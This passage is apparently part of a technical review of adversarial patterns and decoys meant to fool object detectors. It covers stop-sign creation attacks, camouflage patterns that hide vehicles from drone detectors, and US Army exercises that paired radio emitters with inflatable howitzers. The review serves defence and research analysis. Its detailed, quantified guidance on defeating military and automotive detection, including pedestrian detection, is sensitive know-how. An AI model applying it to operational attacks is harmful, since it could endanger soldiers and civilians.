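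In both experiments, the classifier had to give some label to a picture that already contained an object. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tried to make a detector report stop signs on a bare surface, which is closer to a decoy. Their detector, YOLO v2, proposes 1,805 boxes per picture. The calculation first raised the network's estimate that a box contained any object to 0.2, then raised the probability that the object was a stop sign. Once that probability passed 0.5, the product of the two values reached the detector's threshold of 0.1.

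The researchers stuck several copies of the pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 3 m. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. The detection threshold was very low, at 0.1, and a detector set to 0.5 could have discarded many of those reports. The result also depended heavily on the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement. The researchers called the result preliminary and said it varied because they had simulated fewer conditions for this pattern than for the ones that hide objects. A poster meant to hide a real stop sign worked in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, in videos that began 9 m away.

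The difference between 25% and 79% matters a great deal for tracking software. If the software requires detections in at least six out of ten frames, and frames are independent, a pattern that works in 25% of frames meets that requirement in only 2% of ten-frame stretches, while one that works in 79% meets it in 96%. Real frames are not independent, so a pattern is more likely to work for a while and then fail for a while.

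### Creating once or hiding every time

Hiding a stop sign from YOLO v2 requires keeping all 1,805 boxes below the threshold, while making it report a false one takes only a single box above it. But a blank wall has no sign-like features for the designer to build on. Which task is easier also depends on how the system uses its detections over time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found an extreme case in ordinary cars. They showed a sign to four recent models for one to three seconds, hid it, and waited for up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four models still remembered the sign and kept it in memory until the car had passed the spot. A hiding pattern must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, and a creation attack only once. If a pattern succeeds with probability x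 at each of m independent moments, then:

- chance that a false sign registers = 1 − (1 − x)^m
- chance that a real sign stays hidden = x^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 97% and 3%. Wang and colleagues also reproduced a hiding pattern and a creation pattern, both from *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). When they counted success frame by frame on the network used to compute the patterns, hiding succeeded about three times as often as creation. When they allowed for the memory, creation had the higher success rate, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding.

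Some military software may work like the cars. A reconnaissance system that marks each detection on a map and leaves it there would keep a false truck after detecting it in a single frame. A strike drone has to keep detecting its target throughout its approach, so a decoy pattern would need a high success rate the whole time.

### Printed creation attacks since 2025

Most recent work tries to hide real objects from detectors. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns that shield soldiers from detection by drones, and two other groups, Woo and Lee, and Shrestha and colleagues, tried to hide vehicles from above. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian stood in front of a moving car with a sheet of A4 paper on their chest. The detector identified a person with more than 90% confidence when the paper was blank, but detected nobody when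 the pattern was printed on it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes person detection as extensively studied, and the attacks it lists hide people from detectors. These attacks also matter for civilian safety because a car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill them.

The main exception is a creation attack on traffic-sign recognition. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator, a program that draws pictures from a written description, instead of adjusting each point separately. Their program searches for a picture that matches a description, such as a sign with a ghost painted on it, and that a detector reports as a stop sign. The picture is meant to look like graffiti or an advertisement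 to a driver.

The researchers printed the pictures as 60 cm posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 m, at several angles and in three kinds of light. On average, the attack succeeded in 83.3% of frames. For false stop signs, the rate was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. For false 5 km/h speed-limit signs, it was at least 96.6% in all three conditions. The posters also fooled the sign recognition of two production cars from leading brands in 97% of tests, though the researchers had no access to the cars' software.

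A 60 cm poster at 30 m looks as large to a camera as a 7 m truck at 350 m, so the distances are more comparable to those in drone warfare than they seem. The use of stop signs is a bigger difference, because a stop sign is flat, has a standard design, is meant to be recognised and is seen by drivers mostly from the front, whereas a truck has depth, comes in many models and looks different from every side. Ma and colleagues' success with signs may therefore be close to the best case for a creation attack.

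### What the designer knows about the enemy's network

All these calculations need a network to work on, and an army would rarely have the enemy's. Guesmi and colleagues distinguish three situations. With full access, often called white-box, the designer has the network's structure and its internal numbers, perhaps because someone has captured an intact drone and extracted the software. With query-only access, the designer can submit pictures and read the answers but can't look inside. With no access at all, the designer computes the pattern on another network, called a substitute, and hopes that it transfers. (Many researchers use "black-box" for both of the last two.)

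Designers who can only query a detector need many responses to compute a pattern that fools it. *Budget-Aware Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) cites an earlier method that used up to 110,000 queries. With an enemy drone, designers can see only whether it attacks. That feedback is slow, uses up a decoy each time and may reflect a human pilot's decision. The Ukrainian workshop that learned from hits on its 250 decoys had far fewer results to work with than that method used.

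A substitute is more realistic. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American research institute RAND, measured how much each piece of knowledge is worth. Their target was a small classifier that labelled 73% of simple test pictures correctly. They altered the pictures digitally with five levels of knowledge about it:

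| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The network itself | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

On these figures, attackers who lack knowledge of the model succeed almost as often as those who have it. But Zhang and colleagues changed every pixel of tiny pictures, which nobody can do to an enemy camera's images from outside. They also counted any wrong label as a success, whereas a decoy must produce one particular label. If the errors in the last row were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would come up in only about 9% of pictures. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a creation attack would transfer.

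Printed patterns transfer much less reliably. Wang and colleagues tested the four cars with three published methods for hiding signs, chosen because they had already transferred between research networks. In 28 of 30 combinations of method, substitute network, sign and car, the pattern never worked. The other two combinations both involved stop signs and the same model of car. Part of the reason is probably that the cars remember signs they have detected, so a pattern fails if the car detects the sign even once.

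For creation attacks, Ma and colleagues compared their method with older ones on eight detectors. They resized and rotated each design digitally and placed it in 1,000 scenes that had no stop sign. The table shows how often each detector reported a stop sign.

| Detector | Zhao's pattern | Generated picture without the word "STOP" | Generated picture with the word "STOP" | Ma's picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
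| YOLO v3 | 98.6% | 1.8% | 31.0% | 92.8% |
| YOLO v4 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 28.2% | 78.6% |
| YOLO v5 | 0.5% | 8.3% | 39.9% | 82.2% |
| YOLO v11 | 3.0% | 11.9% | 44.4% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% | 36.5% | 71.7% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7% | 44.4% | 78.2% | 100% |
| DETR | 4.3% | 11.9% | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| SSD | 1.8% | 6.0% | 28.1% | 81.8% |

Zhao and colleagues computed their pattern point by point on YOLO v3, where it worked almost perfectly. It was nearly useless against every other detector, including the next version of YOLO. A decoy with such a pattern would work well against a drone that its designer had captured, but would fail after the drone's next software release.

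The two middle columns come from an earlier method that steered an image generator mainly by text prompts. Putting the word "STOP" on the picture tripled the method's average success, from 15.3% to 45.8%. Real stop signs carry the word, so all eight detectors probably learned it. Ma and colleagues removed the word but apparently kept enough of a sign's general look to succeed on networks they had not used in the calculation. Their patterns still partly imitate a sign, even if a driver wouldn't recognise the imitation.

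The exact percentages call for some caution because results vary with test conditions. DETR reported Ma and colleagues' picture in 42% of the simulated scenes but in 99% of frames when they filmed the printed poster head-on in sunshine. The difference between the first and last columns is too large for this variation to explain.

Designers can improve the odds by computing a pattern on several substitute networks, as Brown and colleagues did. In their strictest test, they computed a sticker on four networks and tried it on a fifth. It still worked, but to fool an unknown network reliably, the sticker had to cover a much larger area than an attack tailored to a single picture and a known network. A decoy has room for a large pattern, which can cover its whole surface.

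### Close imitation or a computed pattern

A decoy maker can get a decoy detected by copying the real vehicle closely or by covering a cruder shape with a computed pattern. Copying requires no access to the enemy's network, because any network that finds trucks was trained on pictures of trucks. Wang and colleagues' control tests illustrate this, though they were not designed to test it. Ordinary stop and speed-limit signs were put up on the roof of a car park, where no such sign belonged, and all four cars recognised the kinds they were built to recognise every time.

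A computed pattern may also fail to fool a second network on the same aircraft. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a printed pattern hid a stop sign from a car's detector at 20 and 25 m. A second network, which traces the outlines of objects in images from the same camera, still found the sign, and the disagreement revealed the attack. The same kind of disagreement would expose a dummy truck that only the detector reports.

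Imitation also works better than computed patterns at a distance. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that in poor light, at sharp angles or from far away, the camera recorded only a sign's shape, general colour and lettering, and the pattern stopped working. They suggested that an attack would then have to change those large features, for instance with attachments that alter the sign's apparent shape. For a decoy, this means building the right outline. Wang and colleagues describe another remedy, in which Zhao and colleagues nested a small pattern for short range inside a larger one for long range. This raised the share of successful frames from under 70% to over 80%. No pattern works once the whole vehicle is only a few pixels long in the image.

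The added cost depends on how the maker already builds decoys. Ma and colleagues ran all their calculations on a single graphics card, and Britain's decoys for Ukraine already consist of printed sheets, so printing a different image on them would add almost nothing. The main expense is learning enough about the enemy's software to build a good substitute for it, then repeating the work when the software changes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper, more practical and more effective, but they left decoys for future work. A maker can build a plywood howitzer without knowing anything about the software, and it also fools people.

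The greatest weakness of computed patterns is that they don't fool people. Brown and colleagues thought that someone who noticed their garish sticker might take it for art. That doesn't matter on a kitchen table, but an operator who sees a truck-sized abstract picture in a Ukrainian field will not order a strike on it. Ma and colleagues' pictures have the same drawback by design, since they were meant not to look like signs to drivers.

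The two approaches can be combined. A designer can start with a good imitation, whose surface is p₀, and let the computer alter the paint only slightly:

p* = arg max ( E[s] − λ × E[D(p, p₀)] )

D measures how different the new surface looks from the original, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. Athalye and colleagues used this form, which is why people could still recognise their turtle as a turtle. On a dummy truck, the computer might shift the shade of the cargo cover or sharpen the edges around the wheels, and an operator would still see a truck.

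However, a tighter limit leaves less to gain. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that patterns for hiding vehicles became less effective as they became more practical, and there is no obvious reason decoys would be different. A good copy of a truck may already score nearly as high as a real one, leaving little for a computed pattern to add. The pattern could help more on a poor copy, such as canvas over a wooden frame, if the designer has obtained the detector.

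## Tests of computed patterns on vehicles

Researchers have tested many computed patterns on vehicles, almost always to hide them. These tests are useful to a decoy designer because they measure how much a vehicle's surface can change a detector's score when its outline stays the same. But most took place in simulators or on small model vehicles, and the study with the most realistic military footage did not put a pattern on a vehicle.

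### A faint pattern over the whole frame

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 study by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research institute TNO, used footage of nine vehicles from an American government database. Seven were Soviet-designed military vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a tractor towing a howitzer, and the others were a pickup truck and an SUV. Each drove around a circle 100 m across while cameras filmed it from 1,000 to 5,000 m away. The study used footage from distances up to 4,500 m, including daylight video and both day and night video in mid-wave infrared, which records heat.

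They trained YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, on this footage and then computed a single pattern to stop it from detecting vehicles. Software adds the pattern to every frame, changing each pixel's brightness by at most about 3% of the full range (8/255). Untrained viewers don't notice the change, though an experienced operator might. The pattern covers the whole picture and exists only in the video data, so it can't be painted on a truck, and an attacker would have to break into the camera or its video stream to use it.

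The researchers measured the result by average precision, as most studies of this kind do. This single score combines precision and recall over the whole range of thresholds:

average precision = ∫ precision d(recall), for recall from 0 to 1

A perfect detector scores 1, or 100%. The table shows daytime infrared results for a pattern computed only from footage at 1,500 m.

| Distance | Score without pattern | Score with pattern | Reduction |
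|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The seven reductions have a mean of 89% and a median of 90%, although the abstract gives a median of more than 95%. The perfect result at 4,500 m means little, because the detector barely worked at that distance even without the pattern. Random noise of the same strength lowered the scores by less than 1%, and a shuffled copy of the pattern lowered them by 16%, so the pattern's effect came mainly from the arrangement of its pixels.

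The type of vehicle made little difference in infrared. A pattern computed on only the SUV and the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, cut the mean score for the other seven vehicles from 0.62 to 0.02 by day and from 0.63 to 0.08 at night. In daylight video, a pattern computed the same way cut the mean from 0.70 to 0.19. It worked least well on the BTR-70, an eight-wheeled troop carrier, whose score fell from 0.92 to 0.41. The vehicles drove in circles, so the footage shows them from every side and in changing positions. The scores are averages over all these views, with no separate figures for front and side views.

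The strength of the pattern mattered much more. A pattern at 8/255 reduced recall from 70% to 4%, while one at 4/255 left it at 72%. Results between those strengths were erratic, with recall at 14% for 5/255 but 37% for 6/255. The calculation evidently produces much better patterns on some runs than on others, so the other figures probably have a wide margin of error too.

Paint would not have the same steady effect across distances. The overlay has the same number of pixels at every distance, but a painted pattern shrinks in the image as the vehicle gets farther away, until the camera can't record it.

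Van Lier and colleagues also applied patterns computed for one kind of footage to the other two, each of which had its own YOLOv3 detector. The reduction in score ranged from 2%, for patterns moved from daylight video to night infrared, to 42%, for patterns moved from night infrared to day infrared. Both the footage and the detector's training had changed, so it is unclear from the test which change weakened the attack. But all three detectors had the same design, so knowing only that an enemy drone runs YOLOv3 would not have helped an attacker much.

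### Patterns wrapped around model cars

Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) computed a small square pattern and repeated it over a car's whole body in *ACTIVE*, a project partly funded by South Korea's Agency for Defense Development. Their software projected the square onto the body along three axes so that the same pattern would fit any car model.

The pattern was computed to fool YOLOv3 and tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. YOLOv3's average precision for cars fell from 91% to 20%. For Faster R-CNN, which was not used to compute the pattern, it fell from 88% to 42%. On a different set of cars, the average precision of the newer YOLOv7 fell from 93% to 42%. The simulated camera was only 5 to 15 m from the car and looked down at no more than 45 degrees, so these figures don't cover the view from directly overhead.

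Realistic lighting can make a pattern much less effective. An older pattern called FCA lowered YOLOv3's score to 52% in the simple rendering program used to compute it. When Suryanto and colleagues transferred the pattern to the more realistic simulator, the detector scored 92%, compared with almost 100% for a plain car. Reflections from the bodywork hid much of the pattern, and sunlight on a real vehicle could do the same.

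Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, wanted patterns that people would find less odd. They used an image generator to draw patterns from descriptions such as "colorful graffiti", while steering it to produce ones that would mislead the YOLOv3 detector. In simulations with various amounts of fog and sun, the detector's score fell from 71.2% to 48.5%. They also tried the published ACTIVE pattern, which lowered the score to 47.3%, a reduction of about a third. The ACTIVE team had measured a reduction of more than three-quarters in its own simulation. The two teams used different weather, camera positions and ways of fitting the pattern to the car, and a pattern's success evidently depends heavily on such choices.

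Both teams then photographed physical scale models. Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two 1:10 Tesla cars, one plain and one patterned, and took 240 photographs of each in five places. Lyu and colleagues used 1:12 models of an Audi and took 96 photographs of each. Both patterns targeted YOLOv3. The table gives average precision for cars.

| Test | Detector | Plain model | Patterned model |
|---|---|---|---|
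| ACTIVE, 1:10 | YOLOv3 | 90.8% | 8.8% |
| ACTIVE, 1:10 | MobileNetV2 | 80.8% | 26.3% |
| ACTIVE, 1:10 | EfficientDet-D2 | 96.3% | 26.3% |
| ACTIVE, 1:10 | YOLOX-L | 96.3% | 40.4% |
| ACTIVE, 1:10 | YOLOv7 | 95.0% | 48.8% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | YOLOv3 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | YOLOX | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | SSD | 70.4% | 23.7% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | CenterNet | 84.6% | 62.8% |
| CNCA, 1:12 | RetinaNet | 91.7% | 69.2% |

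The patterns clearly still worked once printed, and they had some effect on every detector. But YOLOv7, the newest in the table, kept about half of its score, and RetinaNet kept three-quarters. A detector that still performs this well would probably report the vehicle at some point during a drone's approach.

Suryanto and colleagues tested a 1:10 scale model of a Tesla, about 47 cm long, and list camera distances of 5 to 12.5 m. If they measured these to the model itself, it looked as large as a full-size car at 50 to 125 m. A drone is that close only at the end of its approach, when a lock-on tracker may already be steering it. Haze and vibration also affect the image less at a few metres than at several hundred.

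Any unusual paint lowers a detector's score. In Suryanto and colleagues' simulation, random colours reduced YOLOv3's score from 91% to 70%, and a simple camouflage scheme reduced it to 60%. YOLOv3 was trained on everyday photographs, in which few cars wear camouflage. Army paint would presumably not lower the score of a detector trained on army trucks, which is another reason for a decoy maker to copy that paint.

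Lyu and colleagues tested a pattern based on the description "zebra strips". It lowered YOLOv3's score from 71.2% to 56.1%, the smallest drop among the six patterns. This may be the closest published test of anything like the stripes on Russian trucks, but it is a poor guide to them because a computer had tuned the pattern against the detector and the vehicle was a simulated passenger car.

Lyu and colleagues also asked 45 people to rate how natural the cars looked on a scale from 1 to 5. The plain car averaged 4.68, the car with their pattern 2.84 and the one with ACTIVE's pattern 1.84, so an operator would probably notice either pattern. In another test, they varied how far the image generator could stray from its description. With the tightest limit, the pattern was rated 4.79, but YOLOv3 still scored 60.6%. A looser limit gave the best attack, with a detector score of 44.9% and a rating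 of 3.54. With no limit, the rating fell to 1.71 and the detector's score rose to 52.0%. Lyu and colleagues describe a trade-off between looks and effect, but in their results loosening the limit strengthened the attack only up to a point. The least natural pattern was not the most effective, which is mildly encouraging for a decoy that combines good imitation with a computed pattern.

### Repainting vehicles in photographs

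Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report the lowest scores on unfamiliar detectors, in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. Two of them work at the US Army Research Laboratory, which funded the project. Their program redraws the surface of a vehicle in a photograph while trying to preserve the vehicle's shape. It copies the look of either the surrounding ground or something common in that kind of scene, such as grass or water. It also favours changes that lower a detector's confidence.

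The team used 728 aerial test pictures from New Zealand and 400 everyday photographs. The two detectors were Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based ViTDet.

| Pictures | Detector | Original | Copying nearby ground | Copying the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| Aerial | ViTDet | 97.8% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| Everyday | Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 15.0% | 16.6% |
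| Everyday | ViTDet | 91.4% | 19.2% | 12.5% |

The edited pictures also lowered the scores of detectors that the team had not used in the calculation, to between 11% and 40%. When the program copied the surroundings without taking the detector into account, scores stayed between 53% and 92%, so blending in accounted for only part of the effect. Filtering out noise raised Faster R-CNN's score on the everyday photographs from 15.0% to 29.8%. This suggests that some of the effect depended on fine detail, which video compression might also remove.

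These designs are edits to photographs, and an army would still have to paint them onto vehicles. Each design fits one picture and one viewpoint, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model the vehicle's full shape, materials or other viewing angles. A vehicle painted to match the ground beside it would also need repainting whenever it moved.

Copying the scene is meant to solve that problem. The team tested this by pasting two edited vehicles from each of five kinds of scene into five new backgrounds, some of them rainy, foggy or wintry. Faster R-CNN scored 38.2%, compared with 99.5% for the unedited vehicles. But each vehicle looked the same in every background, so the test did not cover wet paint or snow on the roof.

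Another weakness of the aerial pictures is that the program could add detail as fine as 3 cm, much of which the original camera would have blurred. Each original pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground, about what the first section's camera records at 450 m, but the program worked on copies enlarged from 112 to 512 pixels across.

For a physical test, Fang and colleagues printed models 180 mm long, projected the edited pictures onto them in a nearly dark room, and photographed the result with a smartphone close to the projector. The attack succeeded in all 15 pictures, which they report as a 100% success rate. An attack with a true success rate of 82% would still succeed 15 out of 15 times in about 5% of such tests.

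The detection thresholds were also very high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. For some groups, the team reports only that confidence scores stayed below 0.55 or 0.71, so some of those vehicles could have counted as detected at a threshold of 0.5. The camera's view also nearly matched the one for which the program had computed each picture. A truck in sunlight, seen from a moving drone, would be a much harder test.

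### Detecting the pattern itself

A computed pattern can also give a vehicle away. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, pasted ten published patches onto satellite pictures and trained a detector to find them. One source of patches was *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), which had shown in simulation that a fairly small patch could hide several types of aircraft. Van Etten scored the detector by F1, which balances the two kinds of error:

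F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It scored 0.999, where 1 is perfect. However, the test used the same ten patches as the training, so the result shows only that an army can find patterns it already has.

Van Etten's later, harder experiment with drone pictures used 24 new patches, ten of which the patch detector had been trained on. When the patches covered part of each vehicle, the vehicle detector's mean F1 fell from 0.55 to 0.38, but the patch detector's mean F1 was 0.68. Larger and less transparent patches hid vehicles better but were easier for the patch detector to find.

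Two black-and-white patches were exceptions, cutting the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25 and 0.38 while the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suggests that these two patches differed too much from the ten training patches. If so, an army could add them to the training data, and the designer would then need another style. All of these patches were digital overlays, so weather and printing errors didn't affect them.

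A decoy could benefit from this, as with the striped trucks, as long as patterns appear mostly on real vehicles. If armies start putting patterns mainly on dummies, a patch detector becomes an easy way to reject the dummies.

### Mortars and logs in a Czech field

The pattern studies used scale models or edited pictures, but soldiers have also tested ordinary camouflage outdoors on full-size objects. For *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* (2025), Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues at the Czech University of Defence set out six objects on a training range. These included an uncovered mortar, another hidden with grass, a vehicle under a net and two dummy mortars. One dummy was a black plastic tube about 180 m from the observers, and the other was made of cut logs about 360 m away.

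The observers were 23 students, and the test did not use a neural network. They searched first with the naked eye, then with binoculars, thermal devices, a small drone and other equipment. Everyone saw the uncovered mortar with the naked eye. The researchers reported that natural camouflage reduced detection by up to 35% with most devices.

They also report an average "concealment effectiveness" of 70% for the decoys. That would be a good result for camouflage but is a bad one for decoys, which draw no fire if observers overlook them. The logs may have failed because they looked like logs or because they were the farthest object. Each object stood at a different distance, so the test can't separate the effects of appearance and range.

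The results for the equipment don't quite agree either. In one table, the naked eye has the highest success rate, 92%, and the thermal scope has only 70%, yet the conclusions name the thermal scope as one of the two most effective devices. Vitoul and colleagues call the work a pilot study and want to repeat it in summer, since they held only one session, on a clear February day. Even so, the study tests whether anyone notices the object in the first place, which pattern researchers tend to take for granted.

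### Official interest and untested conditions

American military researchers were asking about this subject by 2022, when DSIAC's *Defense Systems Digest* featured an inquiry about which camouflage and deception techniques work against AI on the battlefield. DSIAC is the information centre that distributes the footage TNO used. The inquirer wanted to build reliable target-recognition software, but also saw the need to protect American forces from an enemy's version.

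DARPA later started a project, SABER, to assemble a team that can assess the weaknesses of battlefield AI. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* says DARPA officials warned that nobody had a way to assess deployed military AI for vulnerability to cyber attack. TNO's overlay is a cyber attack of this kind. Physical decoys need no access to the enemy's computers, so a cyber assessment alone wouldn't show how well the software resists them.

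The most obvious gap in the published tests is that none of these teams covered a full-size vehicle with a computed pattern and filmed it from a drone. Painting one truck would cost an army very little, so one may have run this test in secret. A full-size test would also expose the pattern to mud, scratches, faded ink and wrinkled fabric, which simulated fog over a clean car doesn't reproduce.

The detectors also limit how far these results apply to military systems. Suryanto, Lyu and their colleagues attacked detectors trained on everyday pictures, and the Fang team's aerial pictures showed civilian cars. TNO trained its detector, YOLOv3, on military vehicles, but YOLOv3 is old, and its mean score was only 0.55 to 0.70 even without an attack. Van Lier and colleagues say they don't know how well the overlay would work on better detectors. The results are even harder to extend to Russian and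 Ukrainian drone software, because its training data are secret.

Computed patterns have hardly been tested against thermal cameras. None of the painted or projected patterns was filmed with one. TNO used infrared footage but added its pattern digitally. A physical version would need materials that differ in the heat they give off, because coloured paint alone may not show up in infrared.

Tests of decoys are even rarer. Showing that a pattern can make a car harder to detect doesn't show that another pattern could make a canvas frame easier to detect as a truck. The plain cars in these studies often scored above 90%, which supports the view that a computed pattern would add little to a faithful copy at close range. In 2022 Van Etten proposed laying a pattern in an empty field to see whether a detector would report a full car park. Nobody seems to have published a physical version of this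 experiment with vehicles.

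## American exercises and the need to deceive people and other sensors

The US Army has set out decoys in large exercises, where soldiers who play the enemy search for targets with drones, scouts and radio receivers. Published accounts describe whether the mock enemy acted on what it found, but give no detector scores. They suggest that tuning a decoy to a camera's neural network would seldom be enough, because in most accounts a radio signal first drew attention to the decoy, and in several a person then looked at it before anyone fired.

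### Radio emitters beside inflatable guns

In early 2025, the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division trained at Hohenfels in Bavaria against the battalion that plays the enemy there. When this opposing force picks up an interesting radio signal, it always sends a scout or a drone to confirm by eye that something is there, according to DefenseScoop's *Updated network gear allows US soldiers to be more dispersed*. The brigade knew this and built its deception in two parts.

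Colonel Josh Glonek, who commanded the brigade, describes both in TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025). Radio emitters broadcast a signal that the brigade knew its opponents were looking for. Inflatable copies of the M777 howitzer stood next to the emitters, where a scout or drone would find what looked like the expected guns. Glonek gave no details of the signal, but it presumably resembled an artillery unit's radio traffic.

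Soldiers put everything out at night, near the brigade's normal gun positions. By the next morning the opposing force had picked up the signal, and its scouts had seen the inflatables and mistaken them for real howitzers. When it fired on them, the brigade had radars waiting to track the rounds and "destroyed" the opposing guns with simulated return fire. Glonek told DefenseScoop that this happened within six hours, and told TWZ that the opposing force fired at the decoys three times during the exercise.

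This account comes from Glonek, who commanded the brigade that used the decoys. He didn't say how many it set out, so three attacks could be a high success rate or a low one. DefenseScoop also interviewed an officer of the opposing force, but quotes him about the brigade's radios, not the decoys. Ammunition costs nothing in a simulated battle, so the opposing force may have fired more readily than an army short of shells.

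The officer's remarks help explain the result. His soldiers had trouble finding the brigade's signals because the brigade sent much of its traffic by satellite. With so few signals to detect, an emitter that imitated a familiar one would have been easy to notice. A more suspicious opponent might have asked why one gun position was emitting so much more than the others.

Neither account mentions detection software. Without the emitters, a decoy howitzer might have stood all night with no camera overhead, even if a neural network would always have classified it as real.

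### Opponents with different habits

In August 2024, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division loaded $30 Raspberry Pi boards with the radio signatures of headquarters and flew them on small drones over a training area in Louisiana. One real battalion kept radio silence while the decoys made it look like two. In one instance, the opposing force used about half its artillery on empty ground, according to DefenseScoop's *Cheap electronic decoys providing Army units more flexibility and options on battlefield* (2024).

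The opponent fired on the signal alone, though nothing at that spot looked like a military unit. DefenseScoop's *Army unit to mature electromagnetic deception tools* (2025) explains that the 10th Mountain brigade added inflatables because its opponent would have gone to look. The 101st has since learned from its success, and when it detects a suspicious signal, it can send a drone or call on "AI and human analysis" before it shoots.

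*Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025), written from the viewpoint of an intelligence trainer at the National Training Center in California, describes the fixed sequence in which the opposing force there checks targets. Receivers locate a command post by its emissions, a large drone confirms that it exists, and artillery fires. The drone stays only long enough to confirm the target before it flies to the next one, so a decoy has to pass only a brief visual check.

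Dolan also suggests a way to avoid the visual check. If the defenders shoot down the drone and block any scouts, the enemy may conclude that they are guarding something valuable and fire without confirmation. Dolan reports no case of this happening.

A brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division tried a decoy command post at the same centre. It recorded its own command posts' emissions and played them back elsewhere. The opposing force attacked the false post, and the brigade's commander said that enemy fire never forced the real one to move.

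A cavalry unit in Alaska knew that its opponents used radio detections to direct their drones, so it put "ghost radios" in empty areas, with heated tents and false snowmobile trails around them. Turner Shaw, the unit's commander, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) that the opponents detected the signal and sent a drone, whose operator saw the heat and trails. This "occasionally" led them to launch attack drones at an empty tent kilometres from the unit. The word implies that the same evidence often did not lead to an attack, but Shaw gives no numbers and complains that the Army has no formal way to measure such tricks.

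One of Shaw's examples comes from a Pacific exercise, where Shaw's brigade built a false command post from physical decoys and emitters. The deceived team, from the Army's space and missile defence centre, later confirmed that it had identified the post and was ready to jam it.

### What each sensor can confirm or expose

At a Georgia Tech workshop in January 2023, soldiers and engineering students worked on a portable decoy of the Bradley, an American infantry fighting vehicle. Army Times' *3rd ID soldiers and students develop portable Bradley vehicle decoys* (2023) reports that one team worked on the decoy's appearance, one on its heat and one on its radio emissions. The visual decoy used materials from a hardware store. They wanted a kit that one infantry squad could carry and set up.

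The teams produced early prototypes, and the organisers hoped to merge them into a single "full-spectrum" decoy. Twenty months later, *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (Knight, 2024) still described the workshop as a starting point. Merging the prototypes is difficult because each sensor responds to a different physical property.

A thermal camera exposes a dummy Bradley if its engine deck is as cold as the rest of the hull, or if it shows no warm exhaust when it is supposed to be running. The howitzers in Germany were an easier case because a towed gun has no engine, although its barrel should be warm if it has just fired. Plywood and thin fabric heat and cool faster than thick steel, so a decoy that matches a real vehicle at noon may look too cold an hour after sunset.

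Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo. Most of the waves pass through thin fabric, so an inflatable tank returns only a weak echo unless it contains metal or reflectors. But an object can return a convincing echo without looking like the target. Russia sends unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood, along with its armed Shaheds. The unarmed drones carry a Luneburg lens, a layered ball that sends radar waves back towards their source. Maurin writes that the echo is close enough to a Shahed's for air defenders to treat the drones as a threat. A radar that forms detailed images is harder to deceive, because the echoes have to come from the right parts of the object.

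Radio direction finding measures the bearing from which a signal arrives. Two receivers some distance apart can roughly locate an emitter where their bearings cross. If each bearing may be wrong by 2 degrees, the position at 10 km is uncertain by 10,000 × tan 2°, or about 350 m, to either side. The receivers can establish that something there transmits like a gun, but not that it is one. The inflatable therefore has to be close enough to the emitter for a drone searching that area to find it. The pattern of transmissions also matters. Dolan notes that analysts can recognise a command post partly because its emissions keep coming from one place.

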